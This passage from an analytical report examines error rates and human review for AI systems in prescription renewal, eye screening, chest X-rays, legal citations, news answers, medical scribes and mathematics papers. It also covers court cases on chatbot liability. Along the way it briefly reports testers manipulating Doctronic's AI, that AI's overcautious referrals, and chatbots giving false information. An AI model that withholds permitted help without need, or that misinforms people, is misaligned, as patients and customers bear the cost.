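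The figure was lower in the first five months of the trial. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals.

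The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them. For every 1,000 requests, the results work out roughly as follows:

| What the AI did | What physicians concluded | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | First wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither physician agreed | 22 |
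| Passed the case on | Physician thought this was right | 193 |
| Passed the case on | Physician thought this was too cautious | 87 |

The study covered treatment for new complaints in urgent care, while the trial covers renewals of long-term drugs, and reviewers in the trial could object merely because they wanted a blood test. The fall from 99.2% to 91% therefore doesn't mean that the AI got worse. But the 99.2% Doctronic used to win approval poorly predicted how often physicians would accept its renewals, and the state would have learned more from a test on past renewal requests.

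Agreement is also an uncertain measure of error. A physician may disagree with renewing a drug because they want a blood test first, which doesn't show that the renewal would do harm. In Doctronic's study, experts reviewed the cases where the AI's diagnosis differed from the doctor's and judged the AI's performance better in 36% of them. Utah found that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another, according to *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for a discussion with the medical board. If so, some of the 9% reflects ordinary differences between doctors.

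The AI and the reviewers can also agree and both be wrong, because the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention newly diagnosed kidney disease, the AI and the physician may both approve a drug that is no longer safe. Even an agreement rate of 100% would not rule out such errors. The state's memo lists other facts that pharmacy records may lack, including recent blood pressure readings, a pregnancy, and a hospital's decision to stop a drug.

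The 97% figure is also biased because the second physician saw only cases where the first had not agreed with the AI. The second review could therefore turn an objection into an approval, but not an approval into an objection. If a second physician had also reviewed the 655 approved renewals and objected to 5% of them, that would have added about 33 disputed cases to the 22. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and experiments with decision aids suggest that seeing the AI's recommendation first made some of them more willing to accept it. Utah has since begun an independent review of the data.

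Agreement also depends on how many requests are straightforward. If the cases the physicians called too cautious were fit for renewal, a program that approved every request would have matched the first reviewer about 74% of the time. Doctronic's AI matched about 85% of the time, counting its referrals as well as its renewals. On that assumption, the AI did about 11 percentage points better than automatic approval, a smaller advantage than the 91% figure suggests.

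If the 3% of recommended renewals that neither physician accepted were all errors, that would be too many for most drugs. Suppose a review costs $4 and catches every bad renewal. At that rate, dropping the review saves money only if a bad renewal costs less than about $133 on average. That may be true for allergy tablets, but it would not be for blood thinners, where one mistake can cause a stroke or a serious bleed. The true error rate could be well under 3% if most of those patients only needed a routine test, or above it if the AI and its reviewers often missed the same errors.

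Three months into the trial, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on it, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and physicians as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers found weaknesses when they tried to manipulate the AI, though the state thinks the system's safeguards protect typical users. A physician had to approve every prescription renewal, so this record is evidence about the AI and the physician together.

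### The medical board's objections

In April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They also argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to check whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works and whether it conflicts with anything new. A patient who keeps getting renewals without that assessment, they wrote, may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

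The state refused the next day. Its main reason was that a physician still reviewed every renewal, so patients were receiving the normal standard of care. It added that medical specialists had vetted the plan before launch, and it invited the board to examine the results. These reasons answer the call for immediate suspension fairly well, but not the medical objection, which is about what happens once the physician's review ends.

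The May 2026 memo addresses that question by comparing the AI with how renewals normally happen. Doctors covering for colleagues often approve refill requests from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can give emergency refills from dispensing records alone. Requiring a full medical record would therefore hold the AI to a standard that several ordinary channels don't meet. It would also exclude some of the people the service might help most, since an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

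This argument relies on a comparison with human doctors, but the state has not measured how well they perform. By the memo's own account, national data on how carefully doctors review each renewal are limited, and a patient's earlier records matter most in long-term illness, the area where Doctronic works. Independent physicians with access to full medical records could settle much of the dispute by grading a random sample of renewals from Doctronic and from ordinary clinics, without knowing which were which.

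The state accepted some of the criticism. The memo recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or have a free video visit, without making either compulsory. It also recommends removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For the three anti-clotting drugs, it proposes that patients answer questions about bleeding before every renewal, see a physician after about 90 days and have reviews twice a year after that. The state later reported in slides that it had removed one drug and clarified the process for others.

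Opposition continued through the summer. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the board's call for suspension, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards. The state set up a joint working group with the board. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told the Associated Press that members had essentially heard that they had no say (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). According to the same article, Doctronic expects to move soon to fully automated refills.

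Seven months after launch, the trial was still in phase one. The agreement's first 12 months ended in late October 2026, and it allows a single extension of up to 12 more. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state has added trials in prescription renewal, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that an AI may now issue a patient's first acne prescription, but doctors must review every case. The published five-month results include no renewals that reached a pharmacy without a physician's approval.

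Doctronic may also change the system before review ends. Adam Oskowitz, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune it to approve more of the cases where physicians found it too cautious. That would help patients who would otherwise wait for their blood pressure pills, and going without them is dangerous too. But a more permissive system will probably also approve more renewals it shouldn't, and the first 250 patients will have tested the stricter version. The state's AI office has described overcaution in a new system as welcome and is in no hurry to reduce it. If Doctronic loosens the system, the count of 250 patients should start again.

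### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels in the retina and cause blindness, but treatment works well if doctors find the damage early. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to look for this damage without a doctor interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and the program either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

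The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. People with symptoms such as blurred vision or floaters should see a specialist instead. The program screens only for diabetic eye disease and cannot rule out other diseases, such as glaucoma.

Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the program, and his colleagues published its main trial in 2018. Before the trial began, they set goals for the program to detect 85% of people with the disease (sensitivity) and clear 82.5% of people without it (specificity). Staff with no experience of photographing the retina tested patients at ten primary care sites. An independent reading centre judged the same patients from more detailed photographs and scans.

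Among 819 patients with usable results, the program detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease (87%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (90%). It met both goals, but the 95% interval for sensitivity ran from about 82% to 91%, so the true sensitivity could be below the 85% goal.

Of the 581 people the program cleared, 25 had the disease, so 4.3% of its negative results were wrong. That makes unchecked use easier to justify than the program's miss rate of one case in eight might suggest. The error rate among negative results would be lower in a clinic with fewer sick patients. If 10% of patients had the disease, it would be about 1.5%.

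This rate is easier to accept because the disease usually develops slowly and a patient with a false negative should be tested again a year later. If the errors were independent, only 1.6% of cases would be missed twice, although the same cause may hide the disease both times. The alternative is also often no test. When the FDA authorised the program, it noted that about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year. If specialists detected every case they examined but saw only half of 1,000 people with the disease, they would find 500. The program would find about 870 if all 1,000 took the test during a routine visit.

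In older studies that compared eye doctors' examinations with detailed photographs, the doctors detected as few as a third of the patients with disease. A standard that assumed doctors find every case would have kept a useful program out of clinics.

Later evidence supports the case for easier access. In a trial with 164 young people with diabetes, published in 2024, everyone offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor. The FDA has cleared competing programs, and American insurers have had a billing code for autonomous eye screening since 2021. Use still grew slowly at first. An analysis of US insurance claims found about 15,000 for the test by June 2023, although about 38 million Americans have diabetes.

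### Reporting normal chest X-rays

Hospitals take huge numbers of chest X-rays, and many show nothing wrong. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European approval in 2022 to write final reports on some of these X-rays by itself. It issues reports only for images it classifies as normal with high confidence. Every other image goes to a radiologist, so the program never makes a diagnosis.

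Plesner and colleagues tested the program on past X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals and published the results in 2023. Specialist chest radiologists decided which images were really abnormal, and which of those were critical, meaning they needed urgent attention. Plesner's team then compared the program's results with the reports that hospital radiologists had written at the time.

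| | ChestLink | Hospital reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal images missed | 10 of 1,100 (0.9%) | 299 of 1,078 (28%) |
| Critical images missed | 1 of 617 (0.2%) | 39 of 597 (6.5%) |

The comparison overstates the program's advantage. Radiologists often leave out an old or harmless finding that the patient's doctor already knows about, and that would count here as a miss. The figures for critical images are fairer, and the program did much better there too, but it did so by sending most images to a person. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images (28%), and a radiologist who flagged nearly three-quarters of normal images as possibly abnormal would also miss very little.

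A patient whose X-ray nobody looks at needs to know how often the program's "normal" reports are wrong. The program would have issued 130 of these reports, of which 10 (7.7%) were wrong. One of the 10 was critical. The rate is high because nearly three-quarters of these hospital patients had abnormal images. If a clinic did routine checks on healthy people and 5% of the images were abnormal, only about 0.17% of the reports would be wrong, assuming the same miss rate and the same share of normal images cleared. The 0.9% miss rate is the share of abnormal images that the program reports as normal, so a hospital that quoted it to either group would misstate how often a "normal" report is wrong.

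The saving would also have been small. In the Danish hospitals, the program would have handled 8.5% of the images, or 130. At $10 per radiologist's reading, reporting those automatically would save $1,300. If a radiologist would have caught the one critical case the program missed, the saving is worthwhile only if that miss would cost less than $1,300, which is hard to believe. One case is too few for a reliable rate, but on these figures the program makes more sense for routine checks than for hospital patients.

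A second Danish study, which Plesner and colleagues published in 2024, tested a different company's program on 1,961 patients. At settings that caught at least 95.4% of abnormal images, the program missed critical findings no more often than the hospital reports did, but its mistakes tended to be more serious for the patient than the radiologists'.

### How the three designs compare

| | Utah renewals | Eye screening | Chest X-rays |
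|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may decide alone | Renewal of a listed drug, after phase one | Whether an adult with diabetes needs an eye specialist | That an image is normal |
| Where doubtful cases go | A physician | An eye specialist | A radiologist |
| Accuracy required or measured | No figure required | Goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity | 99.1% sensitivity and 28% specificity measured |
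| How human review ends | In three phases during use | After a trial before sale | After checks at each hospital |

All three systems have a narrow job and can pass cases to a person, but Utah's is the least narrow. The eye program answers one question from one kind of picture, while Doctronic's chatbot in Utah has to discuss any of about 190 drugs and rely on what the patient remembers. A test that covers all of that is harder to write, which makes the lack of a pass mark more worrying.

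The systems also balance the two kinds of error differently. ChestLink accepts many false alarms to avoid misses, because a false alarm only leads to a reading that a radiologist would have done anyway. The goals for eye screening were nearly the same for both errors. Referring a healthy person uses up a specialist's appointment, and a clinic that referred almost everyone would lose the benefit of screening. For prescriptions, the right balance varies by drug. Delaying a laxative or renewing one needlessly does little harm, but either error can be fatal with a blood thinner. A single limit for every drug on the list would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

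Removing review in stages suits tasks where real requests differ from anything in a test. Oxipit recommends a similar sequence for ChestLink. A hospital first runs it on past images, then has people check its reports on new ones, and finally lets it report alone. This gives each hospital an error rate for its own patients. In Utah's middle phase, physicians learn how the AI performs when its decisions reach the pharmacy without prior review, and they still find errors soon enough to phone most patients, though this offers little protection against a drug that causes harm within a day.

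Whether a company must pay for mistakes affects how carefully it decides to end human review. The maker of the eye program takes responsibility for wrong results and carries malpractice insurance. In Europe, a revised product liability law will explicitly cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026. In Utah, the agreement preserves patients' right to sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance, according to Medical Economics (2026). But in May 2026 the state found that the company's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees.

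Doctronic charges $4 per renewal. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 injures a patient and the average injury costs $10,000. A company that had to pay in full would pay an average of $10 per renewal, more than it charges, and would have reason to keep physician review or drop the riskier drugs. With a $200 cap, the average would fall to 20 cents, and ending the review would look profitable at the same error rate. The state proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals, and its later slides list updated terms that clarify liability.

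## Field records: AI text in courts, news, clinics and mathematics

Utah decided in advance what its prescription trial would record. Most AI text is used without such a plan, and the evidence about its errors comes from people who looked for them afterwards. Some of that evidence is a count with no rate, such as the 2,184 court cases in which someone relied on material an AI had invented. Journalists found significant problems in 45% of chatbots' answers about the news, and OpenAI withdrew 3 of 722 mathematics papers the day after posting them.

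### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, who teaches AI and law at HEC Paris, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented, usually citations to cases that don't exist. It generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. The database held 129 cases around May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 1,545 by 4 June 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The legal technology company Vaquill reports 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Between those June and October counts, the database grew by about five cases a day.

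These numbers can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. Courts have found invented material in about 0.2% of them if there have been 1 million, or about 0.02% if there have been 10 million. The growth is just as hard to interpret, because wider use of AI or closer checking by judges would produce it even if the tools were getting better.

The database also misses invented citations that no judge noticed and those that lawyers removed before filing. It therefore reflects how carefully people check as well as how often AI tools are wrong. A tool could invent many citations and hardly appear in the database if its users looked up every one.

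Error rates are easier to estimate in academic publishing, where the total number of papers is known. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) cites an audit of the 4,841 papers that the machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025. The software company GPTZero found invented citations in 53 of them, or 1.1%, and all 53 had passed peer review. The rate per citation is much lower, roughly 1 in 2,400 if the 53 papers contained about 100 invented citations in total and the average accepted paper has 50 references. But that estimate includes papers written without AI, and GPTZero may have missed some invented citations.

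Looking up a court case takes about two minutes, or $5 of a lawyer's time. The loss from missing a false one is harder to estimate. Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* counts 342 US cases up to October 2025, with a highest penalty of $31,100. Charlotin's database now lists more than four times as many US cases, so the highest penalty may well be larger. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Courts also issue warnings or order lawyers to pay the other side's costs.

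The break-even error rate of about 0.1% for citations assumes a loss of $5,000. If courts noticed every false citation, a $31,100 fine would lower that rate to about 0.016%. The full loss is larger than the fine, because the other side has to pay someone to search for cases that don't exist, and the client may lose an argument that a real case would have supported.

### Automatic citation checkers

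A program that spots false citations could replace many of these lookups. Charlotin offers one, and some academic conferences already screen papers with similar tools. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger compared 13 independent checkers, 12 of them language models, and also tested several that could search databases. More than half of the computer science references they used were false. Some of these false references cited papers that don't exist, and others gave a real paper the wrong authors, title or venue.

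The table applies some of the results to 1,000 references, 20 of which are false. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger consider this 2% rate realistic for a conference.

| Checker | False references caught | Real references flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 59 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 176 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 420 | 4% |
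| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 488 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 706 | 3% |

Most of the models took between 1 and 10 seconds per reference, so most of the time goes to people checking the flags. At two minutes per flag, a person needs about 6 hours to check Claude Sonnet 4.6's flags and almost 24 hours to check DeepSeek-V3.2's. Looking up all 1,000 references by hand would take 33 hours.

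False alarms would be a bigger problem if false references were as rare as the NeurIPS audit suggests. At that rate, 1 in 2,400, Gemini 2.5 Pro would raise about 250 flags for every false reference it found. Each flag could also lead a conference to accuse a named author, so Kim and colleagues recommend that a person review every flag before anyone acts on it.

For a lawyer, a false alarm takes only two minutes to look up, while a missed false citation may cost $5,000, so a checker's catch rate matters more than its false-alarm rate. If a checker did as well on court cases as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on academic papers, and 2% of a brief's citations were false, about 0.2% of the citations it didn't flag would still be false. That is above the break-even error rate of about 0.1%, so the lawyer should look up the rest too. If only 1% of the brief's citations were false, the rate among unflagged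 citations would fall to about 0.1%, and the lawyer could stop after looking up the 17% or so that the checker flagged.

Those figures need to be tested on real court citations before anyone relies on them for legal work. The benchmark covers only academic references, and most of its false ones were made by altering real references or asking a language model to invent them. It also checks only whether a reference's details are right, not whether the source supports the argument.

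Access to databases helped less than one might expect. Searching them raised GPT-5.1's catch rate, but the model also flagged more real papers, because it tended to treat a paper as invented if any one database lacked it, and every database has gaps. Kim and colleagues suggest flagging a reference only when several databases lack it or when the details conflict, and sending other doubtful references to a person.

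They also built a two-stage checker. A rule-based program compares each reference with databases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the checker caught 99% of false references and flagged 4% of real ones. If 2% of references were false, about a third of its flags would be right. But the team developed the rule-based program alongside the benchmark, so they treat the checker's measured performance as an upper limit.

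A checker's error rate can change without warning. Between May and September 2026, the share of real references that Claude Opus 4.7 flagged rose from 7% to 15% under the same model name. Kim and colleagues, who used the model through an outside service, attribute the rise to changes in what the service was running. Many models also do worse on recent papers. GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of real references from 2021 to 2023 but 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, most likely because the newer papers weren't in its training data. A checker could also flag a lawyer's citation of a real ruling from last month for the same reason.

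### Chatbots and the news

In May and June 2025, public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from what audiences search for, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" According to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report from the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and some kind of issue in 81%.

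Journalists graded answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own. An issue counted as significant if it materially affected the one being graded. For accuracy, this meant an error that could materially mislead the reader. An answer with correct facts but no source could therefore count towards the 45%.

The third column of the table comes from the report's raw counts and leaves out misquotations, which the journalists graded separately.

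| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant accuracy issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 14% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 18% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 20% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 16% | 15% |

Gemini was by far the worst overall, yet it had the lowest rate of serious factual errors. The accuracy column, where the average is 17%, is the relevant one for someone who only wants the facts. Anyone planning to check the answer also needs good sources, and would have had much more trouble with Gemini.

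The assistants also made errors on easy questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, down from 3% in an earlier BBC study.

The broadcasters' method partly explains the harsh results. They asked each assistant to use their own material where possible, then judged how well it had done so. They also have an interest in the result, since assistants compete with them for readers. But the journalists were given written definitions and examples to follow, and project teams checked every issue the journalists marked as significant.

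The study is also out of date. On the BBC's questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the first study to 37% in the second, and developers have since replaced most of the models. When the second study came out, the EBU was looking for ways to repeat it on a rolling basis. Until someone repeats the study with current models, these rates are better evidence of which errors to look for than of how common they are now.

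If opening and reading a source to check an answer about the news takes a minute worth 50 cents and always exposes any error, checking at a 17% error rate is worthwhile only when a wrong answer would cost the reader more than about $3. Wrong answers to most casual questions cost less than that. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Many of the others may be making a reasonable choice, but someone deciding whether to cancel a trip because of a strike has enough at stake to justify opening the link.

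Checking an answer against its sources can also fail. Significant sourcing problems affected 31% of the answers. Some links led to pages that didn't support the claim, and some answers had no sources. Asked a serious question about Elon Musk, Gemini cited a satirical radio segment, and the link led to a video from a different news organisation.

News organisations bear part of the loss. In a BBC survey of British adults that the EBU report cites, 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. A reader deciding whether to click on a link has no reason to consider this damage, and neither does an AI company unless someone makes it pay for the damage.

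### Notes that doctors didn't write

Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a visit and draft the note for the patient's record. Asgari and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked for the scribe company Tortus, had doctors compare AI-written notes with transcripts of the visits. Their paper, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, reports that 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contained a hallucination. The doctors rated 44% of these as major, meaning they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

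At these rates, if errors are independent, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination and 18% would contain a major one. Both shares would be lower if errors tend to cluster in the same notes.

Omissions were more common. Of all the sentences in the transcripts, 3.45% were relevant to the note but left out by the AI, and the doctors rated about 17% of these omissions as major. The omission rate is per transcript sentence and the hallucination rate is per note sentence, and transcripts are much longer than notes. If a visit produces 100 spoken sentences and a 30-sentence note, the average note would have about 0.6 major omissions and 0.2 major hallucinations. Omissions are also harder for a doctor to spot.

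These results average over many versions of the software, including some that did badly, and the models are now old. Asgari and colleagues reduced the number of major errors by changing the instructions and the steps the program followed.

Doctors also make mistakes in notes they write themselves. Bell and colleagues (2020) surveyed US patients who had read their notes. About one in five reported a mistake, and about 40% of those patients considered it serious. The survey counted patients who noticed a mistake in any of their notes, so it can't show how AI notes compare with human ones. But it shows that a standard of zero errors would rule out human notes too.

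Reading the note is clearly worthwhile at the older models' error rate. If 18% of notes have a major error that would cost $100, and a doctor who spends $4 worth of time reviewing each note catches 80% of those errors, the review prevents about $14 in losses per note. The benefit would be smaller if doctors caught fewer errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, a few of which contained planted errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unchanged. The exercise was a simulation, and replies are shorter than visit notes, but it suggests that a doctor's signature doesn't guarantee a careful reading.

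If a wrong dose or a missing allergy stays in the record, the patient bears most of the harm. The doctor who signed the note is responsible for the error, although it may cause harm years later, when a different doctor relies on the record.

### Mathematics: 722 papers and one wrong sign

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on, so the three failures had the same cause.

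Three papers out of 722 is 0.4%, but that counts only errors found in one day, and mathematicians can take months to read a difficult paper. The release was also selective. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the papers cover fewer than one in ten of them. The error rate would probably have been much higher if OpenAI had published an answer to every problem.

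If a specialist needed 40 hours at $100 an hour to check each of these papers, checking them all would cost about $2.9 million. At an error rate of 0.4%, this would be worthwhile only if the average false paper did nearly $1 million of damage. Most papers in pure mathematics have few readers, and a false one mainly wastes their time. The damage is greater when other results depend on it, as with the three withdrawn papers.

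A computer can now do much of this checking. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI writes out a theorem and its proof in enough detail for a program to verify every step. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena. None of the three withdrawn papers came with any.

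Formal proofs now take far less work to write. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

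### What a proof checker leaves to people

If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions in the code by the rules of logic. A person still has to confirm that the definitions and theorem in the code match those in the paper. Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean looks correct but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

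Lean accepts those two lines as a statement but would reject any proof of them, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the code covered only the case n = 3, Lean would accept a valid proof of a result known since the 18th century, and a careless reader might think Lean had verified the whole theorem.

OpenAI's release had a similar problem, though OpenAI never said that the code always covered the main result. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. A reader who assumed that a computer had checked the main theorem whenever there was Lean code would have been wrong about 13% of the time. Those theorems may well be true,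 but readers have to check them some other way.

Comparing the two statements is usually easy for someone who knows Lean. It becomes hard when the theorem uses concepts that aren't yet in Lean's standard library, which human experts have reviewed. The AI company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and according to Xena, Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false.

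Someone also has to run the code. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. He could confirm that Lean accepted the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has had a bug that could have let it accept a false proof, but such a bug is a much smaller risk than a sign error in an unchecked paper.

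In the break-even formula, Lean's catch rate is close to 100% for errors in a proof and close to zero for errors in the statement being proved. People still have to check the statement, but reading it often takes minutes, while reading the proof could take weeks. Few other fields can use this method, because nobody can write a formal definition of an accurate news summary or a complete medical note.

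In August 2026, after complaints about how OpenAI had credited other researchers, a company spokesperson told Scientific American that OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of an earlier set of mathematical results (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). In practice this means correcting or withdrawing papers, which doesn't give mathematicians back the time they spent building on a false result.

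### Who pays for a chatbot's mistake

When a company's chatbot gives a customer wrong information, the company may have to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before a British Columbia tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement discounts. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after the trip.

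Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including C$650 in damages. It found that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to think one part of the airline's website was more accurate than another. Under that reasoning, customers don't have to check a company's chatbot against the company's own policies, and the company pays for errors it could have prevented.

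But few customers will go to a tribunal over C$650. If one wrong answer in 50 leads to a payment of C$812, the airline expects to lose about C$16 per wrong answer, while each customer who relies on one loses C$650. If a check costs C$1 and finds every error, checking saves the airline money only when more than about 6% of answers are wrong. If customers' losses are counted instead, checking is worth the money above an error rate of about 0.15%. The ruling gives companies some reason to check, but much less than the harm to customers would justify.

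Developers have been more successful at avoiding liability for general-purpose chatbots. *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) concerned a ChatGPT answer to a journalist that falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon established that the claim was untrue and never published it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and partly because the false claim had not harmed Walters. The result might have been different if the journalist had believed the claim and published it, but then Walters would probably have had a claim against the journalist as well.

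A developer can be responsible under German law for what its chatbot publishes. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg issued a preliminary order against xAI after its chatbot Grok posted a false claim about the funding of the campaign group Campact. Grok posted the claim publicly from an account run by xAI, whereas ChatGPT gave its claim about Walters to one person who knew to doubt it. Such an order bars the company from repeating the claim but doesn't compensate anyone who has already relied on it.
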